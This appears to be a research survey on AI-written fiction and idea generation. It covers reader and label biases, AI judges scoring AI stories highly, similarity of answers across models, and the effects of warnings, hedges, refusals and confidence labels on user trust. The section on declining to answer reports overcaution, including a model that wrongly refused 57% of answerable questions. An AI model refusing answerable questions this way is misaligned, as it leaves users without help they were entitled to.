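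The choice of excerpts for the interviews probably increased the writers' shock. Before each interview, the researchers sent the writer 15 pairs of excerpts in which the AI's version had been preferred. Ten pairs set the AI against the writer's own work, and in the other five the writer had personally preferred the AI's excerpt to a colleague's. The selection included prompted excerpts, although experts had rejected most of those. A random sample of the prompted pairs would have largely confirmed the writers' expectations.

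### Why studies disagree

Lay judges and experts gave different kinds of reasons for their choices. Lay judges praised excerpts that "flowed" or were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Experts wrote more, and looked at the narrator's perspective, particular images, and whether a passage explained feelings that the dialogue had already made clear. The groups sometimes agreed, as when an expert and a lay judge both preferred the fine-tuned AI's imitation of Marilynne Robinson, the expert for the rhythm of its repeated clauses and the lay judge because it was poetic.

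Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to measure such differences. They combined five earlier datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and calculated 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of emotion. They picture a reader's opinion of a story as a weighted sum:

$$U_j(x_i) = \sum_{f=1}^{d} w_{jf}\,x_{if}$$

Here $x_{if}$ is the amount of feature $f$ in story $i$, $w_{jf}$ is how much reader $j$ cares about that feature, and $d$ is the number of features. Suppose there are only two features, and one reader gives readability a weight of 0.8 and thematic development 0.2, while another does the reverse:

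| Story | Readability | Thematic development | Score from the first reader | Score from the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Each reader is consistent, but they rank the stories in opposite order. If a chatbot wrote A and a novelist wrote B, whether a study finds that AI or people write better will depend on which kind of reader it recruits.

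To estimate what real readers prioritize, Marco and colleagues trained a separate program for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader had scored higher. They then checked which features the program relied on. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, responded to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, responded to the development of themes, variety of expression and the story's emotional course.

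This fits earlier results, in which average readers tended to favour AI and literary experts favoured professional authors. But the experts and non-experts in these datasets mostly read different texts. For example, business students rated film synopses by amateurs and a small language model, while critics rated GPT-4's writing against that of the novelist Patricio Pron. Part of the difference between the groups could come from the texts, or from how skilled the human writers were. The method also shows how much a feature mattered to a reader, but not whether the reader wanted more or less of it.

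Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment is better evidence that judgments of quality depend on the reader, because both groups of readers judged the same pairs and differed by 38.7 percentage points on the quality of prompted writing. The gap shrank to 6.7 points after fine-tuning, so readers with different priorities can agree if a text offers something to both.

### The same text under another name

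Readers' beliefs about the author also affect how they judge the same text. Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* using *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. In 2025, 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two versions better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

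| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

GPT-4's text did 13.7 points better with human judges when it was attributed to Queneau than when it was attributed to GPT-4. With AI judges, the difference was 34.3 points. The texts were identical, so these differences come from expectation alone.

Swapping the labels, however, attributes both GPT-4's text to a human and Queneau's to a machine. Among human judges, GPT-4 did 7.5 points worse with correct labels than with no labels, and 6.2 points better with swapped labels. These differences are closer to the effect that one true or false label might have in everyday reading.

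The human label also named a celebrated author, so some people may have been responding to Queneau's reputation. Haverals and Martin repeated the test only with AI judges, using the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found a similar bias. For people, the effect of fame still can't be separated from the effect of human authorship. The researchers suggest that the models learned their bias from human writing and human preferences, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the models' bias is so much larger than people's.

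In a Villanova University study, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg asked 1,682 adults to rate six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. To separate the quality of the text from the effect of the label, they told each participant, sometimes falsely, who the author was. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers liked the AI stories better than the human ones, and rated them particularly highly when they believed a person had written them. Rhein-Zeitung's *ChatGPT schreibt für viele die fesselnderen Kurzgeschichten* (2026) interprets the result as a gap between what readers enjoy and what they would like to enjoy. The label effect is more convincing than the AI's lead, because it comes from comparing the same stories under different labels, while the lead is based on only three stories from each side.

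The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that people rated creative writing lower when they learned that AI had written all or part of it. The researchers tried to reduce this bias, with little effect.

But a lower rating doesn't always change what people do. In *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to more than 650 people. Half were told that AI wrote it, and half that Brown did. The AI label lowered ratings, but both groups spent similar amounts of money and time on the story.

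None of these experiments appears to have asked readers beforehand how good they expected the writing to be. The researchers infer the expectation from its effect on the ratings. Morabito and colleagues did record expectations before people used a model, but they asked about its general intelligence, not a particular piece of creative work. So it is unclear whether a reader who marks down a labelled story expected it to be bad, or expected it to be good and objected to how it was made.

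### When a program gives the score

Developers can't hire trained writers every time they change a model, so they depend on automatic scores. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares such scores with human ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by five language models. Human readers and a language model rated every story, with its source hidden, from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities.

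| Quality | Human readers: human stories | Human readers: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration (amount of detail) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Human readers rated the AI stories significantly higher on elaboration and authenticity, with no significant difference on the other measures. The AI judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so its creativity scores would be useless for choosing between the five models.

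The judge did little better at ranking the human stories. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement about the order and 0 is none, its ratings scored 0.23 for creativity, 0.31 for elaboration and 0.01 for surprise. A language model can detect detail but seems unable to predict whether a twist will surprise readers.

Scores based only on features of the text were no better. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text one could piece together from snippets on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity. Marco and colleagues cite earlier findings that professional authors score 66% higher on this index than language models and that training on human preferences lowers a model's score by about 30%. Those findings may be correct about borrowed phrases, but they are little help in predicting how creative a reader will find a story.

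Correlations are low partly because human readers disagree. If readers differ nearly as much as the general readers did in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, no score can match all of them. But disagreement doesn't explain the perfect marks, because the human readers' averages were far below 5.

AI judges don't always prefer AI writing either. The 13 models that compared Queneau with GPT-4 were evenly divided when they saw no labels, perhaps because Queneau is a stronger writer than the people who wrote the 100 stories, or because the question was about matching a style. A language model used as a judge can favour AI prose when the source is hidden and rate the same prose lower when the source is disclosed. The GPT-5 scores in the study by Morabito and colleagues agreed well with those of human raters, so an AI judge can work for some tasks, but a developer has to check it on each one.

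### More detail, more apparent originality

Longer explanations make people more confident that a factual answer is right, and automatic raters make a similar mistake with creative ideas. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) used a standard creativity test in which people think of unusual uses for a shoe and a fork. With three minutes per object, 81 Italian psychology students produced 1,265 ideas, while ChatGPT-4o produced 3,548 in 81 separate chats.

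Two trained people and three automatic raters scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5. Two of the automatic raters, OCSAI and CLAUS, were models fine-tuned on human scores for this test, and the third was ChatGPT-4o. The researchers used each rater's scores to divide the students into a more creative half and a less creative half.

| Source of the ideas | Human raters | OCSAI | CLAUS | ChatGPT-4o |
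|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.99 | 2.87 | 3.31 | 3.49 |
| More creative students | 2.11 | 2.70 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| Less creative students | 1.96 | 2.62 | 2.96 | 2.37 |

All three automatic raters ranked ChatGPT first, while the human raters ranked the more creative half of the students first. Their lead over ChatGPT means less than it seems to, because the researchers chose those students for their high scores. All the students together averaged about 2.0 with the human raters, practically the same as ChatGPT.

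ChatGPT tends to add detail to its ideas. A student might say "use the shoe as a little garden", whereas one chatbot's answer in an earlier study was a "Portable Zen Garden" with fine sand, pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks. When Domanti and colleagues reduced every answer to its core idea, the automatic raters no longer scored ChatGPT higher, so the detail had apparently raised its scores. Some of that detail may have come from the procedure, since the students spoke their ideas aloud under a time limit and ChatGPT wrote its ideas without one.

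The correction doesn't always work. An earlier study also kept only the core ideas, but OCSAI still rated those from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 as more original than people's. How much to cut is also debatable, because removing the toothpick rake from the Zen garden changes the idea raters judge and takes away what is arguably its cleverest part.

### What is known about newer models

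Nobody seems to have repeated the expert comparison with the models of late 2026, so the 82.7% figure applies to chatbots about two years old. *Fabula* (2026) lists writers' familiar complaints about AI fiction, including clichés, a lack of subtext and predictable endings, and says that newer models appear to write better. It cites the fine-tuning experiment as evidence, but the improvement there came from training a 2024 model on particular authors, which doesn't show that a newer chatbot writes better when a user just asks for a story.

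Comparisons of more recent models tend to use automatic measures. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compared opening chapters by a model built for fiction, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The specialised model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven measures, and Claude led on three, including whether the initial situation is clear and whether the point of view stays consistent. Such narrow questions avoid asking a language model how good the writing is, a judgment the paper considers unreliable, but a chapter could pass all of them and still be dull.

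Tests with human readers have mostly been informal. A *New York Times* quiz in March 2026 compared passages by Claude Opus 4.5 with passages by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Hilary Mantel, and readers struggled to tell them apart. According to SmarterX, the writer Ben Mauk objected that a few sentences can't show what a writer does over thousands of words. Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, calls the quiz deeply flawed but still thinks most people would have trouble identifying well-prompted AI writing and would probably prefer it.

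The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a similar test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, four of them by AI. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* puts the number of voters at 964, and AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that three of the four highest-rated stories were by AI. That is enough voters to rank the stories reliably, but too few stories to show whether AI or people write better. If authorship made no difference, AI would still take at least three of the top four places about 24% of the time.

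AI fiction still has a recognisable style, but many readers either don't notice it or don't mind it. When a contender for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of using AI in May 2026, few readers could tell from the prose whether they were true, and the writer went on to win. Language models are much better at recognising AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could each name the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

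## Why many users get similar ideas

A chatbot may suggest a slogan or gift that is new to the user but that it has also suggested to thousands of others. This hardly matters for a gift, but a slogan or a story plot loses value if competitors have it too.

### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. One group wrote without AI. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five such ideas. The writers had no control over the prompt, so GPT-4 received the same prompt for everyone with the same topic, such as an adventure on the open seas.

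Another 600 people then rated the stories. Compared with stories written without AI, stories by writers who could get one AI idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty, and stories by writers who could get five scored 8.1% higher. Ratings of usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher, respectively. Writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained the most, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

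To see how much the stories resembled each other, Doshi and Hauser used an embedding, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when the vectors representing them point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of the others in its group and multiplied the result by 100. The score was 0.87 points higher for writers with access to one AI-generated idea, and 0.72 points higher for those with access to five, than for writers without AI ideas.

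These increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among the stories written without AI. The average score without AI was about 90, so similarity itself rose by roughly 1%. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, quote the two percentages as increases in similarity, which makes the effect look about ten times as large. The range is still a sensible basis for comparison, because short adventure stories for the same readers all score high on this measure.

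The writers seem to have stayed fairly close to the ideas GPT-4 gave them. Their stories were about 5% more similar to those ideas than stories by people who saw none.

### Different models, similar answers

Everyone in that experiment used the same model, but switching to another chatbot may add little variety, because different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, and describe 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

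Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family each produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Those two are closely related, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases.

In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map and saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

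Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* with 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found that such a map keeps only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers, and that programs for grouping the answers using the full data never divided them into two groups. They also had Claude Fable 5 read all 750 answers about time and record what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, weaving accounted for only 3.3%.

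The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, but the correction is little comfort to anyone who wants an unusual metaphor, since one idea dominates instead of two. (Jiang and colleagues' paper exists in more than one version, and the milder one speaks only of two regions that stand out on the map.)

### How often two people get the same metaphor

If two people each receive an answer drawn at random from the 750, the chance that both answers contain the river is

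$$0.805 \times 0.805 \approx 0.65$$

or about 65%. For two users of the same chatbot it is probably higher. Suppose half the models used the river every time and the other half 61% of the time. The overall share would still be 80.5%, but two users of the same model would both get the river in about 69% of cases on average.

Some answers listed several metaphors, which at least gives the user a choice. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river, and the chance that two of these answers match rises to 72%.

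Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated the effective number of ideas, which takes account of how common each idea is:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of idea $i$. Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3. Four ideas with shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give only 1.8, because the rare ones add little. For the 617 single metaphors, the effective number was 1.86. Counting every metaphor in every answer raises it to 6.23, but much of that variety comes from the lists, which only five of the 15 models tended to produce.

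Among the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which included love, travel and the internet, time had the least varied answers within each model. Across all 12, the most common idea made up an average of 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. If its share were exactly 48%, two people would both get that idea about 23% of the time.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

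Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whether or not they express the same idea, so the comparison with 0.1 can make 0.8 look closer to repetition than it is.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program decided which ideas were different. A score above 0.8 is so often reached by different ideas that it is weak evidence that two people got the same one.

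Some of the similarity remains after this correction. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 61.2% of pairs of responses to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The newer models did no better on the original measure, with an average similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model.

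Jiang and colleagues didn't collect answers from people, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. Humans have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand people asked for a metaphor might well choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but stopped because they suspected that AI had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, which leaves open whether there is one.

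### Are people more varied?

Product ideas offer a cleaner comparison, because one set of human ideas dates from before chatbots were common. In 2021, 50 MBA students proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compares 200 of these ideas with 200 generated by GPT-4. College-age raters were more willing to buy GPT-4's products, and 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from the model. But GPT-4's ideas were much more similar to one another than the students' ideas were.

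The table gives a diversity score, which is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs, so a higher score means more variety. These scores can't be compared with those in the story and metaphor studies, which used a different embedding.

| Source of the product ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 0.773 |
| Four models from different companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with random personas | 0.757 |
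| GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, 2023, ordinary prompt | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

Writing style explains little of the gap between the students and GPT-4 in how varied their ideas were. When a language model rewrote all the ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed three earlier studies and found that AI ideas were more alike than human ideas in every comparison, though only slightly for GPT-3.

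The last row is the most relevant to ordinary users. In most of the other tests, a model wrote many ideas in one session, where its earlier ideas were part of the input and it could avoid repeating them. This isn't possible when people ask for one idea each in separate chats. As a result, 100 people may get much the same idea, even though a company that requests 100 ideas at once may get a fairly varied list.

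More variety isn't always better. People were less willing to buy a product the further the student's idea for it was from the nearest AI idea. GPT-4 seems to have avoided some poor ideas as well as some original ones.

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, made a similar comparison with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were very short stories, slogans for a smartphone and unusual uses for objects such as a shoe. The models wrote one answer per request, as they would for separate users. Azad and Baten divided each model's diversity by that of people working without AI:

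$$\rho = \frac{1-\kappa_A}{1-\kappa_H}$$

$\kappa_A$ is the average similarity of the AI's answers and $\kappa_H$ is the average similarity of people's answers, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For slogans, $\kappa_H$ was 0.596 and GPT-5.4's $\kappa_A$ was 0.926, so the ratio $(1-\kappa_A)/(1-\kappa_H)$ is 0.074 divided by 0.404, or about 0.18. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's slogans were as varied as people's. The first number in each cell is for an ordinary prompt, and the second is for prompts that asked the model to write as people with 32 different personalities.

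| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.37 / 0.62 | 0.49 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.72 |
| Slogans | 0.18 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.96 | 0.66 / 0.93 |
| Uses for objects | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.31 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.77 |

With ordinary prompts, all nine ratios were clearly below 1. But these ratios depend on embeddings, so they have the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues point out. For the task about uses of objects, Azad and Baten also measured how often two answers described the same basic use. By this measure, the ratios were 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude and 0.94 for Gemini. The models still repeated themselves more than people did, but the difference was much smaller than when measured with embeddings.

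The comparison may also slightly favour people. Each human participant produced several slogans or uses, and the researchers picked one at random, whereas each model gave only one. If people start with obvious ideas and move on to stranger ones, the human sample includes some of the stranger ones.

Azad and Baten go on to estimate how much of the value of being different a user loses when $X$ others use the same model:

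$$1 - e^{-X\Delta}$$

$\Delta$ is the AI's average similarity minus the human average. For GPT-5.4's slogans it is 0.331, which gives a loss of 28% with one other user and 96% with ten. It is reasonable to expect the loss to grow with the number of users, but the percentages are hard to take literally because the formula treats a difference in average similarity almost as if it were the probability that two slogans clash.

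### What prompts and personas change

A user can ask for something less obvious. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, such as asking the model to avoid clichés or to choose a different metaphor from the one most models would give. All five made the answers more varied by the embedding measures. The strongest effect came from telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With this and the other most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified.

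The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Many more answers were also too hard to classify, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were good. These prompts make the most common answer less frequent, but it isn't clear that they add new ideas.

Asking a chatbot for bolder versions of existing ideas can make them more alike. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o do this twice, many of the products ended up with similar features, particularly scents. Very eccentric personas led to less usual ideas, but those ideas also resembled each other. Varying the starting point worked better, either with a range of ordinary personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, or with problems that real students had noticed.

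Wan and Kalman tested whether varied starting points also help people who write their own stories. They repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment, but took the story ideas from a set of 300 that GPT-4o had written in the role of ten different characters. Of the 97 resulting stories, those written with AI ideas were no more alike than those written without them. The average similarity scores were 90.1 with one idea, 90.2 with up to five and 90.6 with none.

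The experiment used so few stories that it could have missed a small effect, though its margins of error rule out increases as large as those in the original experiment. The larger problem is that no group received ideas from the ordinary prompt. The model was also newer than the original one, so the personas may not be the only reason the results differed.

Personas also have to differ between users. If a popular guide tells everyone to address the chatbot as a startling poet, its readers may all get similar metaphors. A company that runs a chatbot could vary the hidden instructions it gives the chatbot. Users can get some of the same benefit by supplying details that few others would, such as a problem they have seen themselves. Using several chatbots also helps, at least for product ideas, where the combined ideas from four companies' chatbots were about as varied as the students' ideas.

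### Do users know?

There is very little evidence on whether people realise that others get similar ideas. In *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, Mikeda (2026) argues that users ask whether an idea is new to them but seldom whether someone else would get essentially the same one, because chatbots don't help them find that out. This is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and has no new data. According to the paper, a 2024 study by Moon, Green and Kushlev found that people often didn't notice their essays becoming more alike.

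The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment gave their own stories similar novelty ratings whether or not they had access to AI. They apparently didn't notice the improvement that readers saw. The researchers didn't ask the writers how much their stories resembled other people's.

*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents a tool that lets users see how similar a model's answers are. The model answers a request 12 times, and the tool shows where the answers cluster and can produce one that is further from the rest. Of 16 people who regularly used AI for creative tasks, 11 were willing to use the tool's strong setting for multiple tasks, compared with three for ordinary output. This suggests some demand for less common text, but it does not show whether the participants had known how much their usual results resembled other people's.

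Nobody seems to have asked a large group of chatbot users to guess how many of 100 other people would get the same idea they did, and then compared the guesses with the real number. For someone who got "time is a river" from the models Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the right guess would be about 80.

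## How interface design and explanations change trust

Users can't see how common an idea is or which sentence of an answer is false, so their judgement depends partly on what the product shows them. Designers can change many parts of the interface, from the chatbot's name to a warning under the text box. Many of these changes raise or lower people's overall trust in a chatbot, but only some help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

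General distrust has a price. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and its users accept all of them. A warning then makes them reject a tenth of the answers, right and wrong alike. They avoid one wrong answer and lose nine right ones. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, the number of right answers lost for each wrong one avoided is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a warning makes users doubt all of a chatbot's answers equally, they reject 9 correct answers for every wrong one when the chatbot is 90% accurate, and 49 when it is 98% accurate. The trade-off therefore gets worse as chatbots improve, although users who check the answers they doubt instead of rejecting them lose only time. A feature that makes people doubt mainly the wrong answers avoids this problem, but it has to provide some information about which answers are wrong.

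### A name, a voice and a typing effect

Many chatbots have a name, write in the first person and display their answers as if someone were typing, all of which suggests a person. Lin cites user studies in which humanlike cues in the interface changed people's judgements of accuracy and risk.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested several such features together in August 2024. Participants divided school mathematics problems between people and an AI, ChatGPT 3.5. One group met the AI as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo, sample answers that appeared with a typewriter effect, and instructions that described its behaviour in the active voice. The other group met it as a "black box", with instructions that avoided any reference to a human being.

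The problems were either blue or green. People solved 78% of the blue ones and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 practice decisions and saw after each one whether their choice had solved the problem. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each colour. The table shows how many of these 20 problems would be solved on average under each plan.

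| Plan | Blue | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do blue, AI does green | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI does everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People do everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |

Of the 59 people who worked with Morgan, 34% gave it everything, compared with 15% of the 58 who had the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best plan, compared with 73% in the black box group.

The black box lowered trust in general, as participants expected less of it and gave it fewer problems during practice. But the difference in full delegation remained when the researchers accounted for initial expectations. People who thought Morgan was good at one colour also tended to think it was good at the other, whereas by the end of practice the two beliefs were unrelated for the black box. This fits the idea that a humanlike presentation encourages human projection.

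The evidence is thin because the difference is only about 20 people against 9. In an earlier round, with groups of 150 and 159, participants who saw the black box were also less likely to delegate fully, but they were no more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so in the second round they labelled the colours "grade school" and "high school". The less humanlike presentation may therefore improve decisions only when users also have good information about the tasks. Because the name, logo, wording and typing effect all changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

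Giving Morgan every problem was also a smaller mistake than refusing to use the AI at all. It led to 1.2 fewer problems solved out of 20, while refusing would have led to 4.3 fewer. Current models solve practically all school mathematics, so giving them every problem would be the best plan, and a presentation that discouraged this would cause underreliance.

### General warnings

A line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warns users that any answer may be wrong without identifying which ones are. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), medical students who saw this warning were no less likely to follow ChatGPT's diagnostic advice than students who didn't. Blanchard and colleagues, who include this trial in their review, found that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

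More detailed warnings can lower trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with four other ways of warning people about the risks of using a language model for health questions. The four alternatives generally made people less comfortable relying on the model instead of a search engine, with the largest decline for medical questions. Participants still preferred the model to a search engine for emotional companionship, regardless of which warning they saw.

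The warnings had the most effect where a mistake could do the most harm, which is partly reassuring. But the experiment measured how comfortable people felt, and comfort can fall equally for right and wrong answers. A search engine also isn't always safer than a chatbot.

A company's marketing can also weaken its warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer usually advertises the same product, and that calling the product reliable or already vetted encourages people not to check its output. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, with a penalty of $193,000, for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

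### Hedges in the chatbot's own words

A verbal hedge applies to a particular answer, so it can give users information that a general warning can't. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions using a search engine based on a language model. When its answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

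A chatbot's use of the first person may encourage users to think of it as a person, but it also seems to make them take its expressions of uncertainty more seriously, so removing the first person could have a drawback.

Small differences in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers, 4% relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% on "I'm pretty certain it's", 84% on "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". With so few people, the gap between "pretty sure" and the other two "pretty" phrases is only seven or eight participants, but a developer who treats the three as interchangeable may still be sending users different messages.

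The experiments on matching wording to model confidence showed that hedges help more when the chatbot uses them on answers that are more likely to be wrong. Hedges placed at random work like a general warning.

### Declining to answer

A chatbot can also decline to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 responses to general questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers in October 2025, some true and some deliberately false. The chatbot never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, depending on the participant's group.

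Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so Nahar and colleagues conclude that people prefer a doubtful answer to none. They may be right, but a lower average rating doesn't show that each participant knew which answers were false. Participants also didn't have to act on the answers, and someone who had taken the wrong medicine because of a false answer might value a refusal more.

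When the chatbot refused to answer only occasionally, giving a reason, such as having found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused often, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rated even the explained refusals far lower than answers. In the group without refusals, the average rating for all responses, true and false, was 3.38.

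Participants rated the answers of a chatbot that sometimes declined to answer as no more accurate than those of a chatbot that never declined, and they were no better at telling its true answers from its false ones. If a chatbot declines mainly when it would have been wrong, the answers it does give are more reliable, and users who don't notice this will trust them too little.

Refusing too often also makes a chatbot less useful. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 hallucinated least often when it attempted an answer, but wrongly refused 57% of the answerable questions.

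### Confidence labels

A product can display doubt separately from the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several such displays in June 2025 with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Under the answer, some people saw a label or a more prominent speech bubble stating high or low confidence, and others saw a confidence level of 85% or 30%. Other groups saw source icons, source icons with a hedge or an assurance in the text, or nothing extra.

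Among those who saw a confidence display of some kind, answers marked as high confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those marked as low. Right answers got 3.77 and wrong ones also got 3.62. A label that the researchers had assigned regardless of correctness thus influenced people about as much as the content did, and neither influenced them much. (One of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day.)

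The labels were unrelated to accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much a reliable label would help, but it does show that people may largely ignore one. People rated the drug answer low with every display, which suggests that the topic made them more cautious than the interface did.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. After that, the type of display no longer affected trust. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that confident errors do particular damage. But the high-confidence label had raised expectations at the start, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the larger fall.

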